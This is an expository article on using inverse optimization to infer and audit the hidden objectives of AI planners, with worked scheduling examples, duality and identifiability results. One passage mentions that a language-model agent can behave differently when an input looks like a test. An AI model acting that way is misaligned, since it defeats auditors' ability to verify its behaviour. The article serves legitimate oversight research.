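# Inverse Optimization as a Way to Audit the Objectives of AI Planners

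## What does it mean to recover a planner's objective?

Inverse optimization is a family of methods from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. Ordinary optimization starts from an objective and constraints and computes the best decision. Inverse optimization starts from decisions that a person or machine has already made and computes an objective under which those decisions would have been the best available. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews uses ranging from inferring drivers' route preferences to inferring the goals behind clinical treatments.

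The same methods could help to audit AI systems that plan, such as software that assigns jobs to computers or divides a budget among users. The operator of such a system usually has a declared objective, a statement of what the system optimises. The system's decisions may also follow a hidden objective, which is any undeclared objective that shapes them, intended or not. Around 2017, one of the objective functions behind Facebook's News Feed gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally spread emotional content. The company detected the problem in 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021, as Cen and Alur (2024) recount in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An outsider who could see only the rankings would have had to infer the factor of five from them.

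### The forward problem

A café manager is planning tomorrow's staffing and needs at least 10 hours of work. Regular staff cost 20 euros an hour and can supply at most 6 hours, while an agency charges 30 euros an hour and can supply any number of hours. The decision variables are the regular hours, x₁, and the agency hours, x₂. The objective is to minimize 20x₁ + 30x₂, subject to the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10, x₁ ≤ 6, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. The best roster uses 6 regular hours and 4 agency hours and costs 240 euros.

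This is a forward problem, meaning the optimization problem that an observer assumes the decision-maker solves. All rosters that satisfy the constraints make up the feasible set. The pair (20, 30) is the cost vector, the list of weights that the objective puts on the decision variables. One concrete case, such as tomorrow with its 10 hours, is an instance. Since the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add them up, the problem is a linear program, which has the general form

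minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b.

Here x lists the decision variables, c is the cost vector, and each row aᵢ of the matrix A, with its entry bᵢ in b, is one constraint. (The limit x₁ ≤ 6 fits the form as −x₁ ≥ −6.)

A constraint is active at a decision x if it holds with equality, aᵢᵀx = bᵢ. At the roster (6, 4), the 10-hour requirement and the 6-hour limit are both active. A vertex is a corner of the feasible set. With n variables, it is a feasible point where n independent constraints are active, that is, rank{aᵢ : aᵢᵀx = bᵢ} = n. The café's feasible set has two vertices, (6, 4) and (0, 10), and for any positive costs at least one of them is optimal.

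Each constraint also has a price, its dual variable λᵢ, which measures how much the best achievable cost rises when the constraint tightens by one unit. An eleventh hour of required work would cost 30 euros more. Cutting the regular staff's limit from 6 hours to 5 would cost 10 more, since an agency hour would replace a regular one. Constraints that are not active have price zero. At an optimal decision the prices account exactly for the costs:

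Aᵀλ = c, with λ ≥ 0.

For a regular hour, this gives 30 − 10 = 20, because the hour helps meet the requirement but uses up part of a scarce supply. For an agency hour, it gives 30 = 30.

Now suppose that an outsider sees the roster (6, 4), knows the constraints and does not know the wages. Which cost vectors would make this roster optimal? Among positive costs, every pair in which an agency hour costs at least as much as a regular hour. The collection of all objectives under which the observed decisions are optimal is the compatible set, or in the vocabulary of Chan and colleagues the "inverse-feasible set":

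{c : cᵀx̂ ≤ cᵀx for every feasible x},

where x̂ is the observed decision. Part of the slack in this set is trivial. Doubling every cost changes no decision, and if all costs were zero every roster would be optimal. A normalisation, for example the rule that the weights sum to one, fixes the scale and excludes the all-zero vector. What remains after that is real ignorance, and in the café there is a lot of it.

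The answer also depends on the constraints being correct. If the outsider does not know about the 6-hour limit, the roster (6, 4) can be optimal only if both kinds of hour cost the same. The compatible set then shrinks to a single normalised cost vector, which is wrong, so a small compatible set is not evidence that the answer is correct.

The calculation also doesn't require the manager to have done any arithmetic. When we recover an objective, we learn that the decisions look *as if* somebody had minimised this cost over this feasible set, though some planners did actually carry out that minimisation.

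### Decisions made step by step

Many planners decide in sequence, and each decision changes the situation for the next. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states (say, how many hours each employee has already worked this week), actions (today's roster), transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s (somebody may call in sick), and a reward r(s,a), a number that scores each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy π is a rule that names an action π(s) for every state. The optimal policy picks, in each state, the action that attains the maximum in

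v(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states and v(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to find good policies by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a policy or from samples of behaviour. This is harder for a sequence of decisions than for the one-day roster, because we can't infer an action's reward from that action alone. An expensive roster on Tuesday may be sensible because it saves the regular staff for Saturday. The underlying question is still the same, and Chan and colleagues write the Markov decision process as a linear program and describe its compatible rewards with the same kind of optimality conditions.

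Two research communities took up the question separately. In operations research, Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, considered traffic planners who estimate what each road costs a driver, then see drivers take routes that are not the cheapest by those estimates. Their method finds the smallest change to the estimates that makes the observed routes the shortest. They also had in mind using it to infer how fast seismic waves cross underground zones from the waves' arrival times. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, extended the idea to linear programs in general and showed that the inverse problem is also a linear program, provided that one measures the change in costs by the sum or the largest of the individual changes. In machine learning, Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed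 the problem for reward functions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that there are usually a great many. Chan and colleagues describe the two literatures as having developed in parallel with little exchange. A recent taxonomy, Dong's *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), classifies inverse reinforcement learning as a form of inverse optimization.

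### Predicting, imitating, and learning what the planner values

People fit objectives to behaviour for several reasons, and a method can do well by one of them and badly by another.

Suppose the outsider at the café infers that regular staff cost 20 euros an hour and agency staff cost 21, when agency staff actually cost 30. This wrong objective still predicts every roster correctly as long as only the workload and the regular staff's availability change, because all that matters then is which staff are cheaper. Now suppose the agency offers a discount of 5 euros an hour. Agency staff actually cost 25 euros after the discount, so the café keeps the same roster. But the outsider now puts their cost at 16 euros and wrongly expects the café to replace its regular staff with agency staff.

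*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) adopts a distinction from statistics between risk consistency, where predictions become as good as the model allows as data accumulate, and estimation consistency, where the estimated objective approaches the true one. Only estimation consistency needs identification, the condition that unlimited, perfect data would leave only one possible objective. The paper's own method focuses on the decision. Given K noisy observations of one repeated decision, its average error under a squared-error loss is at most proportional to 1/√K, so a hundred times more data cuts the bound to a tenth. More repetitions of the same decision do not narrow the set of objectives that would explain it, so the paper reports the whole set instead of choosing one.

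Another aim is imitation, where the engineer wants a machine that does what the expert does. In behaviour cloning, the machine learns a policy directly from demonstrations, without inferring an objective (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Much of inverse reinforcement learning was also built for imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, and use driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's when measured by the expert's unknown reward, but it may never recover that reward. This hardly matters to somebody building a car, but an auditor needs the reward itself. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) makes a similar criticism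 of the field, that its guarantees typically concern learning a policy and seldom whether the data determine the preferences behind an allocation.

Some inverse optimization methods fit weights for purposes other than describing the planner. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) looks for weights whose optimal decisions beat the observed ones on every component. These weights are useful for improving on a mediocre scheduler, but would mislead anyone who read them as the scheduler's own. Ahuja and Orlin discuss road tolls, where the calculation finds charges that would make drivers choose the traffic flow the transport planner wants. These charges are meant to change drivers' choices, not describe their existing objectives. Ahuja and Orlin's basic method also needs care in an audit because it looks for the smallest change to a prior guess. If the auditor uses the declared objective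 as that guess, the method returns it unchanged whenever it is compatible with the decisions, even if many other objectives are also compatible.

An audit needs the planner's values, meaning the weights that determine its trade-offs. The auditor wants to know whether anything undeclared influences the decisions, and what the planner would do after a change like the agency's discount. From the start, Ng and Russell included this use, finding the reward function that a natural system optimises, alongside learning skills from an expert. A weaker result is enough to catch a false declaration. The auditor only has to show that the declared objective lies outside the compatible set, without identifying the true objective inside it.

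### Where an AI planner keeps its objective

In the simplest AI planner, the objective is a line of code, and a program called a solver computes the optimum under written constraints. Dong collects many allocation problems inside AI systems that can be written this way, including choosing which text passages to give a language model, deciding which notifications to send to users, and dividing computing time among queries. Dong notes that the work cited on choosing passages states the optimization problem itself, while the formulations for notifications and computing time are Dong's own translations of systems that may work by other means. An auditor who fits a cost vector to one of these translated systems can conclude only that it behaves as if it were optimizing that objective.

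Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a reward, but the finished policy is usually a neural network that maps states to actions and doesn't contain the reward in readable form. The network may also have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training.

The third sort of planner is a language-model agent, which plans in text. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling* (Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a simulated computing cluster with 256 nodes. At each step the model receives the free capacity, the queue of waiting jobs and a log of its earlier decisions. It writes a line of reasoning and then starts a job, starts a smaller job early, waits, or stops. A separate simulator rejects any action that breaks a capacity limit and sends back an explanation, so the constraints are exact.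 The objective is much vaguer. The prompt describes it as a balance of fairness, short total completion time, high utilisation and high throughput, and allows trade-offs but gives no weights.

Something still has to determine how the planner balances its goals. Jadhav and colleagues tested two models of the time, OpenAI's O4-Mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. O4-Mini's schedules were fairer on two of their workloads, one dominated by long jobs and one by highly parallel jobs. The models might have had different implicit weights, or one might just have been better at scheduling. Results like these can't show which explanation is right, and the same problem arises whenever a planner makes mistakes. In a hybrid approach, the language model writes an optimization model and passes it to a solver. The objective is then written down, but the language model chose its coefficients, which could reflect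 a preference that nobody declared.

Auditors vary in how much of this they can examine. An auditor who has only decisions works from a log of past instances and what the planner did in each. At the café, that auditor would have to wait for the agency to offer a discount. New York City's law on automated hiring tools mostly puts auditors in this position. According to Cen and Alur, its rules require bias audits to use historical data and permit test data only when there is too little history for a statistically significant result. An auditor who can also choose the inputs can enter the discount and look at the resulting roster. Cen and Alur argue that any meaningful audit needs at least this black-box access, because it yields evidence about the system in use. They also say the results are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice, but that guarantee does not hold for a language-model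 agent, which can behave differently when an input looks like a test.

Access to code or weights is the deepest of these, and its usefulness depends heavily on the planner. For a solver, this access is nearly enough because the auditor can read the objective, although the forecasts fed into the solver may still favour someone. The weights of a trained network are millions or billions of numbers that contain no explicit cost vector. The training reward would be more informative, but Cen and Alur count it as part of the training procedure, perhaps a company's most valuable secret. They also point out that one training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. An auditor with full access to a learned planner's weights may therefore still have to infer its objective from its decisions.

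## How does inverse optimization recover a cost vector from an observed plan?

To check directly whether a cost vector belongs to the compatible set, an auditor would have to compare the observed plan with every other feasible plan, and a linear program usually has infinitely many. The prices from the café example replace all these comparisons with a short list of equations.

Take a computing cluster that two groups of customers, A and B, share. Every job lasts one hour. On Day 1 group A wants 8 jobs, group B wants 6, and the cluster has capacity for 10. A scheduler chooses how many jobs from each group go unmet, u_A and u_B. Since at least 4 jobs must go unmet, the forward problem is

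minimise c_A u_A + c_B u_B subject to u_A + u_B ≥ 4, u_A ≥ 0, u_B ≥ 0,

where c_A and c_B are the penalties for an unmet job from each group. (A group can't have more unmet jobs than it asked for, so u_A ≤ 8 and u_B ≤ 6 as well, but neither limit is active in what follows.) The log shows that the scheduler ran all of A's jobs and only 2 of B's, which is the plan (0, 4). The operator's declared objective treats the two groups equally. An auditor wants to know which penalties would explain the plan.

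### The optimality conditions

In the general linear program, which minimises cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, a feasible plan x̂ is optimal exactly when there are prices λ such that

c = Aᵀλ, λ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 for every constraint that is not active at x̂.

It is easy to see that such prices are enough. If they exist, any feasible plan x costs

cᵀx = Σ λᵢ aᵢᵀx ≥ Σ λᵢ bᵢ = Σ λᵢ aᵢᵀx̂ = cᵀx̂.

The inequality holds because x satisfies every constraint and no multiplier is negative. The equality that follows holds because only active constraints, those with aᵢᵀx̂ = bᵢ, have positive multipliers.

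An optimal plan must have such prices. A small step from x̂ in direction d stays feasible as long as aᵢᵀd ≥ 0 for each active constraint, because the inactive constraints have room to spare. If x̂ is optimal, no such step can lower the cost, so cᵀd ≥ 0 for all these directions. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, c must then be a sum of the active vectors aᵢ with non-negative multipliers, and those multipliers are the prices. If c were not such a sum, a plane through the origin would separate it from all the active vectors, and a small step perpendicular to that plane, toward the side containing the active vectors, would be feasible and would lower the cost.

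The vector aᵢ is normal to the constraint's boundary and points into the feasible side. The compatible set is therefore the cone of all non-negative combinations of the active constraints' normals. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the observed plan is the only optimal one when c lies strictly inside this cone, and at least one other plan is equally good when c lies on its edge.

### Day 1 worked through

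Two constraints are active at (0, 4). The capacity requirement u_A + u_B ≥ 4 has the normal (1, 1), and the floor u_A ≥ 0 has the normal (1, 0). The floor u_B ≥ 0 is not active because u_B is 4, so its price is zero. Writing λ₁ for the price of the capacity requirement and λ₂ for the price of A's floor gives

c_A = λ₁ + λ₂ and c_B = λ₁.

Neither price can be negative, so the compatible penalties are all those with c_A ≥ c_B ≥ 0. If the penalties sum to one, A's share lies between 1/2 and 1. Here are four candidates:

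| Penalties (A, B) | Cost of (0, 4) | Lowest feasible cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3) | 2.67 | 1.33, at (4, 0) | ruled out |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 2 | tie with every other way to split 4 unmet jobs |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1.2 | 1.2 | (0, 4) is the only optimum |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | tie with (0, 5) and (0, 6) |

The auditor can reject any claim that B's jobs count for more than A's. The declared objective of equal penalties is still consistent with the plan, but (2, 2) and (4, 0) would have scored just as well under it. Something outside the objective would then have decided against B, perhaps just the order in which the software lists the groups. A single day's plan cannot show whether this happened or whether the scheduler penalises an unmet A job 99 times as heavily as an unmet B job, and repeating the same day would not help.

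With penalties of (0.7, 0.3), the shadow prices are λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.4. An eleventh hour of capacity would reduce the total penalty by λ₁, and dropping one A job to do a B job instead would increase it by λ₂.

### The same conditions as one equation

Multiplying out the conditions gives λᵀ(Ax̂ − b) = cᵀx̂ − bᵀλ. For a feasible plan, then, the rule that inactive constraints have price zero is the same as the single equation

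cᵀx̂ = bᵀλ.

This is the strong-duality form. For any non-negative prices λ with Aᵀλ = c, every feasible plan costs at least bᵀλ, so a feasible plan that costs exactly bᵀλ must be optimal. On Day 1 the equation is 4c_B = 4λ₁, which agrees with the previous calculation. Chan and colleagues treat the two forms as interchangeable when the observed plan must be exactly optimal, but note that they give different measures of misfit when it need not be.

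The auditor has to check separately that the plan is feasible. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2019) shows that the strong-duality equations can have solutions even when the plan breaks the constraints. Suppose a logging error turns (0, 4) into (0, 3), which would mean 11 one-hour jobs in 10 hours. The penalties (3, 4), with dual values of 3 on capacity and 1 on B's floor, satisfy every equation, since both sides come to 12. The auditor would conclude that the scheduler favours B from a log entry that cannot be correct.

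### Why zero has to be excluded

As at the café, zero costs make every plan optimal, so the compatible set always contains the zero vector. Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, show that the zero vector is sometimes its only member. On Day 1 that would happen if the scheduler left (2, 4) unmet and two hours idle, because no constraint is active at that plan and there are no normals to combine. The calculation would then return zero costs and appear to have succeeded, unless a normalisation ruled them out. In that case it would have no solution, and the auditor would learn that the plan was not optimal or that the assumed forward problem is wrong.

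Some normalisations also add assumptions. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one keeps the problem linear, but the sign restriction can exclude many compatible objectives. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and the observed decision (0, 0). The compatible cone contains every non-negative combination of (1, 0) and (1, −1). Only multiples of (1, 0) have no negative entry, so the rule leaves a single answer that the data did not determine. Day 1 avoids this problem because the data already imply that both penalties are non-negative. If the auditor knows one part of the objective, such as a published electricity price, a better option is to fix its weight at 1. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, fix the weight this way for consumers, whose spending enters their objective at a known rate.

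### Picking the cost vector nearest a prior guess

When many cost vectors are compatible, the classical method picks the one closest to a prior guess c⁰. If distance means the sum of the individual changes (the 1-norm), the problem is

minimise Σⱼ |cⱼ − c⁰ⱼ| subject to c = Aᵀλ, λ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 for inactive constraints.

Only the absolute values are nonlinear. We can remove them by introducing a variable pⱼ for each cost, requiring pⱼ ≥ cⱼ − c⁰ⱼ and pⱼ ≥ c⁰ⱼ − cⱼ, and minimising Σⱼ pⱼ. If distance means the largest single change (the max-norm), one variable t replaces all the pⱼ. Ahuja and Orlin showed that both versions are linear programs. They also showed that for some problems, including finding shortest paths and assigning workers to tasks, the 1-norm version reduces to another problem of the same kind.

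Suppose the cluster's operator had instead declared penalties of (1, 2), so that B's jobs count double. The plan (0, 4) rules out those penalties. Under the max-norm, the nearest compatible penalties are (1.5, 1.5). Under the 1-norm, all pairs with equal entries from (1, 1) to (2, 2) are tied for nearest. Both norms therefore give equal penalties, even if the scheduler's actual penalties are (9, 1).

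In general, when the guess lies outside the compatible set, the nearest point inside is always on the edge, where the observed plan ties with another. In an audit, the operator therefore gets the benefit of the doubt even after the plan has refuted the declaration. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) points out that the distance also changes when all costs are multiplied by the same number, although the decisions do not. For example, under the 1-norm, the penalties (1, 1) are at distance 1 from the guess (1, 2), while the equivalent penalties (3, 3) are at distance 3.

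### Weighted terms and curved objectives

Operators rarely describe a scheduler's goals as a cost for each variable. They speak of fairness, delay or energy use, each of which is a known function of the plan, and the open question is how much weight each one gets. The objective is then Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x), with known terms fₖ and unknown weights αₖ. If the terms and the constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and smooth, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the linear ones:

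Σₖ αₖ ∇fₖ(x̂) + Σᵢ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(x̂) = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢ gᵢ(x̂) = 0.

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes in each variable. A plan is optimal exactly when it meets these conditions, provided that some plan satisfies all the inequality constraints with room to spare. The auditor already knows x̂, so every gradient at x̂ is a list of known numbers. The only unknowns are the weights and prices, which enter linearly.

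The choice of terms can matter more than the data. Suppose the auditor believes that the scheduler penalises the square of each group's unmet jobs, so that the objective is w_A u_A² + w_B u_B². The slopes at (0, 4) are 0 for A and 8w_B for B, and the conditions become 0 = λ₁ + λ₂ and 8w_B = λ₁, so λ₁, λ₂ and w_B must all be zero. The same plan that allowed A's share of the weight to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1 under linear penalties now implies that B has no weight. With squared penalties, a small amount of unmet work for A adds almost nothing to the objective, so any weight on B would have led the scheduler to shift some of the shortage to A.

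A wrong choice of terms can also go unnoticed, because the resulting objective may still predict well. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated 200 purchasing decisions over five products using a utility function built from square roots, then fitted a quadratic function to those decisions. The fitted function had a relative error of 6% on new data.

Analysts have to list the possible terms of the objective before they can calculate the weights. For *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed a planner at the chemical company Dow and listed seven. One is the cost of holding stock, four penalise stock levels that are too low or too high at the start or end of a production run, and the other two penalise irregular production cycles and idle time. The researchers rescaled the terms so that large units would not distort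 the weights. The method can give a listed term a weight of zero, but it cannot find an unlisted one, so an auditor looking for a hidden objective has to suspect it and list it first. A badly chosen term can also bring back the problem of the zero vector. Jobs run plus jobs unmet always comes to 14 on Day 1, so an objective made of that sum alone would make every plan optimal.

### Plans in whole numbers

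The squared-penalty calculation treated jobs as divisible, and they aren't. The nearest alternative to (0, 4) that the scheduler could actually have chosen is (1, 3). The observed plan costs 16w_B and the alternative costs w_A + 9w_B, so (0, 4) is at least as good whenever w_A ≥ 7w_B. B's share can therefore be as high as 1/8, and the earlier answer of exactly zero came from allowing fractions of a job. Bodur and colleagues warn that dropping the whole-number requirement can make the answer arbitrarily bad. (With linear penalties Day 1 escapes the problem, because all the vertices of its feasible set are whole numbers already.)

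The KKT conditions fail here because they test small steps away from the plan, and a plan made up of whole jobs can't change in small steps. An exact theory of prices for integer programs replaces the list of prices with a function that assigns a value to every possible combination of resource limits. Chan and colleagues report that the resulting inverse problem has exponentially many variables and constraints.

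In practice, analysts apply the original definition by comparing the observed plan only with the rivals that turn out to matter. *Cutting plane algorithms for the inverse mixed integer linear programming problem* (Wang, 2009) introduced this approach. A master problem finds the weights nearest the prior guess that make the observed plan at least as good as every rival found so far. It is a linear program when distance is measured by the 1-norm or max-norm. A second step solves the forward problem with those weights. If the solution beats the observed plan, it becomes a new rival and adds one inequality, called a cut, to the master problem. Otherwise, the weights are compatible and the search ends.

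For the squared penalties, starting from equal weights, the search goes like this:

| Round | Proposed weights (A, B) | Best whole-job plan | Its cost, against that of (0, 4) | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (2, 2) | 4 against 8 | w_A ≥ 3w_B |
| 2 | (3/4, 1/4) | (1, 3) | 3 against 4 | w_A ≥ 7w_B |
| 3 | (7/8, 1/8) | (0, 4), tied with (1, 3) | 2 against 2 | none |

Day 1 has 53 feasible whole-job plans, and the search needed two rivals. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (2024) explains that the search always ends for an integer linear program because the feasible set has a finite number of extreme points that can serve as rivals. That number can be very large, however, and each cut requires solving a full forward problem, which may be hard.

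Bodur and colleagues' algorithm reduces the computation by looking for rivals in a small neighbourhood of the observed plan first, and widening the search when it finds none. This helps because a few nearby rivals are often enough to describe the whole compatible set, just as (1, 3) alone would have sufficed above. The algorithm solved the largest and most difficult instances in the literature up to that point. The last check still has to cover all feasible plans, because a distant rival could overturn the answer.

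Dixit and colleagues extended the search to 50 past production plans at once, using one master problem and a separate search for rivals to each plan. They allowed for imperfect planners and capped the process at 20 rounds. If an auditor stops the exact version of the method early, the objectives already excluded are still incompatible, because every cut is valid. The remaining objectives may include some that a further rival would have excluded.

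A declared objective is easier to refute than to confirm. One feasible plan that scores better than the observed one refutes it, and anybody can check that plan. To show that the objective is compatible with the observed plan, the auditor must establish that no better plan exists, which can take a great deal of computation for a large integer program. In a related result, Bulut and Ralphs prove that deciding whether some compatible objective lies within a given distance of the prior guess is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

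### Policies instead of plans

A real cluster carries its unmet jobs over to the next day, so the scheduler may have put A first only because B's jobs could wait. A Markov decision process captures this, and it fits the same method because its forward problem can be written as a linear program:

minimise Σₛ v(s) subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The values v(s) are as low as the constraints allow, so they equal the values of the best policy. In each state, at least one constraint holds with equality, and the actions whose constraints do so are optimal. Suppose the auditor knows the policy π̂ and the transition probabilities but not the rewards. A reward function is compatible with the policy exactly when some values v satisfy all the constraints, with equality for the actions a = π̂(s). The unknown rewards and values both enter the constraints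 linearly, so finding the rewards nearest a prior guess under the 1-norm or max-norm is again a linear program.

In *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010) used this formulation to study the timing of liver transplants from living donors. They assumed that patients maximise their expected quality-adjusted life years and looked for the values of different health states that would make the patients' observed decisions optimal.

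Here the auditor has to exclude constant rewards as well as the zero vector. If every action in every state earns the same reward k, then v(s) = k/(1 − γ) everywhere, all actions tie, and every policy is optimal. Requiring the rewards to sum to one does not prevent this, because constant rewards can meet that requirement. The formulation also requires an action for every state, but a log covers only the states the scheduler has encountered.

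### When the constraints are unknown too

Inverse optimization can also infer constraints when the auditor doesn't know the feasible set, but the problem becomes harder because the equation c = Aᵀλ then multiplies unknown prices by unknown constraint coefficients. Chan and colleagues review the cases that remain manageable. If the costs are known and only the constraint coefficients are missing, the auditor only has to shift the constraint nearest to the observed plan until it passes through the plan. If both the costs and the limits b are unknown, the inverse problem becomes a mixed-integer program in which a yes-or-no variable for each constraint records whether it is active.

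A hidden constraint could produce the same Day 1 plan as a hidden weight. Suppose a contract guarantees that all of A's jobs run, which adds the constraint u_A ≤ 0. Its normal, (−1, 0), joins those of the other active constraints, and the only condition left on the penalties is c_B ≥ 0. The plan (0, 4) is then optimal even if nearly all of the scheduler's penalty weight is on B. Dixit and colleagues could treat their constraints as known because these were physical limits and established business rules. An outside auditor would need the operator to disclose any such contract, or would have to test for it.

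## When do observed plans determine the objective?

From the plan (0, 4) on Day 1, the auditor could tell only that group A's share of the penalty was between 1/2 and 1, even though the log and constraints were correct and the scheduler made no mistakes. Under the same ideal conditions, some further observations narrow this range, but not all do.

### Why one plan leaves a cone of objectives

For linear programs, an observed decision is normally compatible with a wide range of cost vectors. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is bounded and the cost vector is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best decision is a single vertex with probability one. The cost vectors compatible with that vertex form a full-dimensional cone, so an auditor could change a typical one slightly in any direction and it would still be compatible. Observing the same decision again does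 not shrink the cone.

The proof considers ties, where more than one plan is optimal. The optimal plans of a linear program form a face of the feasible set, which may be a vertex, an edge or something larger. If the feasible set is bounded and there is a tie, this face has at least two vertices, v and w. These have the same objective value, so cᵀ(v − w) = 0, which means c lies on a hyperplane through the origin. The feasible set has finitely many vertices, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes. Together they have no volume, just as a few lines on a page have no area, so a random cost vector has zero probability of lying on any of them. Day 1's feasible set has five vertices, but with positive penalties, optimal plans tie only when c_A = c_B.

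With n variables, n independent constraints are active at a vertex, and the non-negative combinations of their normals fill an n-dimensional cone. On Day 1, the normals (1, 1) and (1, 0) enclose a 45-degree wedge. A uniquely optimal plan beats every other vertex by some margin. It still beats them after a small change to the penalties, so observing the plan leaves the objective ambiguous.

Observing the same plan again under the same constraints can't help identify the objective, because the cone depends only on which constraints are active at the plan. Ahmadi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 50 variables, where they observed one decision, with noise, between 10 and 10,000 times. In at least 95% of cases, their method returned a cost vector that made the true decision optimal. But the median cosine between this vector and the true cost vector (1 means the same direction,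 0 a right angle) was only 0.07 to 0.23, and it did not improve with more observations.

"With probability one" assumes that objectives come from a continuous distribution, but operators tend to write round numbers. The declared objective of equal penalties lies exactly on the line where plans tie. A scheduler with that objective might leave (2, 2) unmet on Day 1, and this plan would be much more informative than (0, 4), because only the capacity constraint is active at (2, 2) and so the penalties must be equal. However, many linear-programming solvers return a vertex even when plans tie, and then the log looks the same as if the scheduler favoured one group.

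### What a different day adds

On Day 2 group A wants 5 jobs and group B wants 6. A's jobs now take two hours each, B's still take one, and the cluster has capacity for 12 hours of work. Running everything would take 16 hours, so the scheduler must drop at least 4 hours of work:

2u_A + u_B ≥ 4.

It can do this by dropping two A jobs or four B jobs. The capacity constraint's normal is now (2, 1).

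Suppose the scheduler again leaves (0, 4) unmet. The active constraints are capacity and A's floor, which gives c_A = 2λ₁ + λ₂ and c_B = λ₁, so c_A ≥ 2c_B. Equal penalties of 1 are no longer possible, because the total penalty would be 4 at (0, 4) and only 2 at (2, 0). If the scheduler leaves (2, 0) unmet instead, the active constraints are capacity and B's floor, which gives c_A = 2λ₁ and c_B = λ₁ + λ₂, so c_A ≤ 2c_B.

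| Observed plans | A's share of the penalty | Equal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) on Day 1 | 1/2 to 1 | compatible |
| (0, 4) on a thousand copies of Day 1 | 1/2 to 1 | compatible |
| (0, 4) on Day 1 and (0, 4) on Day 2 | 2/3 to 1 | ruled out |
| (0, 4) on Day 1 and (2, 0) on Day 2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | compatible |

When an auditor combines several instances, the compatible set is the intersection of the sets from each one, so adding an instance can shrink it or leave it unchanged. For example, if Day 1's capacity fell to 9 hours and the scheduler left (0, 5) unmet, the same two constraints would be active and the cone would not change. Day 2 helps because it changes the exchange rate between the groups, so that dropping one A job now frees as much time as dropping two B jobs. In general, if A's jobs take r times as long as B's, the scheduler's choice shows whether c_A/c_B is above or below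 r. An auditor could therefore close in on the true ratio using a log with enough different values of r, but not one that only alternated between Day 1 and Day 2.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) gives a general condition under which observed plans determine the objective. For every wrong objective, there must be a positive probability of drawing an instance on which that objective and all those close to it lead to different decisions than the true objective does. The set of objectives compatible with the observed plans then shrinks to the true objective as random instances accumulate.

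This is because the normalised objectives outside any small region around the true one form a closed and bounded set. Each of these objectives has a neighbourhood that some kind of instance eliminates, and a finite number of such neighbourhoods cover the set. Random instances will eventually include every kind needed to eliminate them all. The argument doesn't show how many instances this takes, and an auditor who can choose the instances may need far fewer than if they were drawn at random.

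The condition often fails when the instance never changes. Babier, Chan and colleagues (2018) point this out in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* for data that all come from one fixed linear program. Sequential problems add ambiguity, because different reward functions can make the same policy optimal in every state.

### When one plan is enough

With linear penalties, every unmet job in a group adds the same penalty, whereas with a strictly convex objective each one adds more than the last. A scheduler with a strictly convex objective shifts the shortage between the groups until one more unmet job would add the same penalty in either group. An auditor can then infer the ratio of the weights from how the shortage is split.

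Take the squared penalties w_A u_A² + w_B u_B² on Day 1, and suppose that jobs are divisible and the scheduler leaves (1, 3) unmet. Only the capacity constraint is active, so the optimality conditions are

2w_A = λ₁ and 6w_B = λ₁.

This gives w_A = 3w_B, so A's share is exactly 3/4. If jobs come only in whole numbers, the auditor has to compare (1, 3) with its neighbours (0, 4) and (2, 2) instead, and A's share can be anywhere from 5/8 to 7/8.

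The simplest case has no active constraints. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) consider an objective ½xᵀQx − θᵀx, where the auditor knows the curvature matrix Q but not the preferences θ. The best decision is x̂ = Q⁻¹θ, so the auditor can recover θ = Qx̂ from one observed decision.

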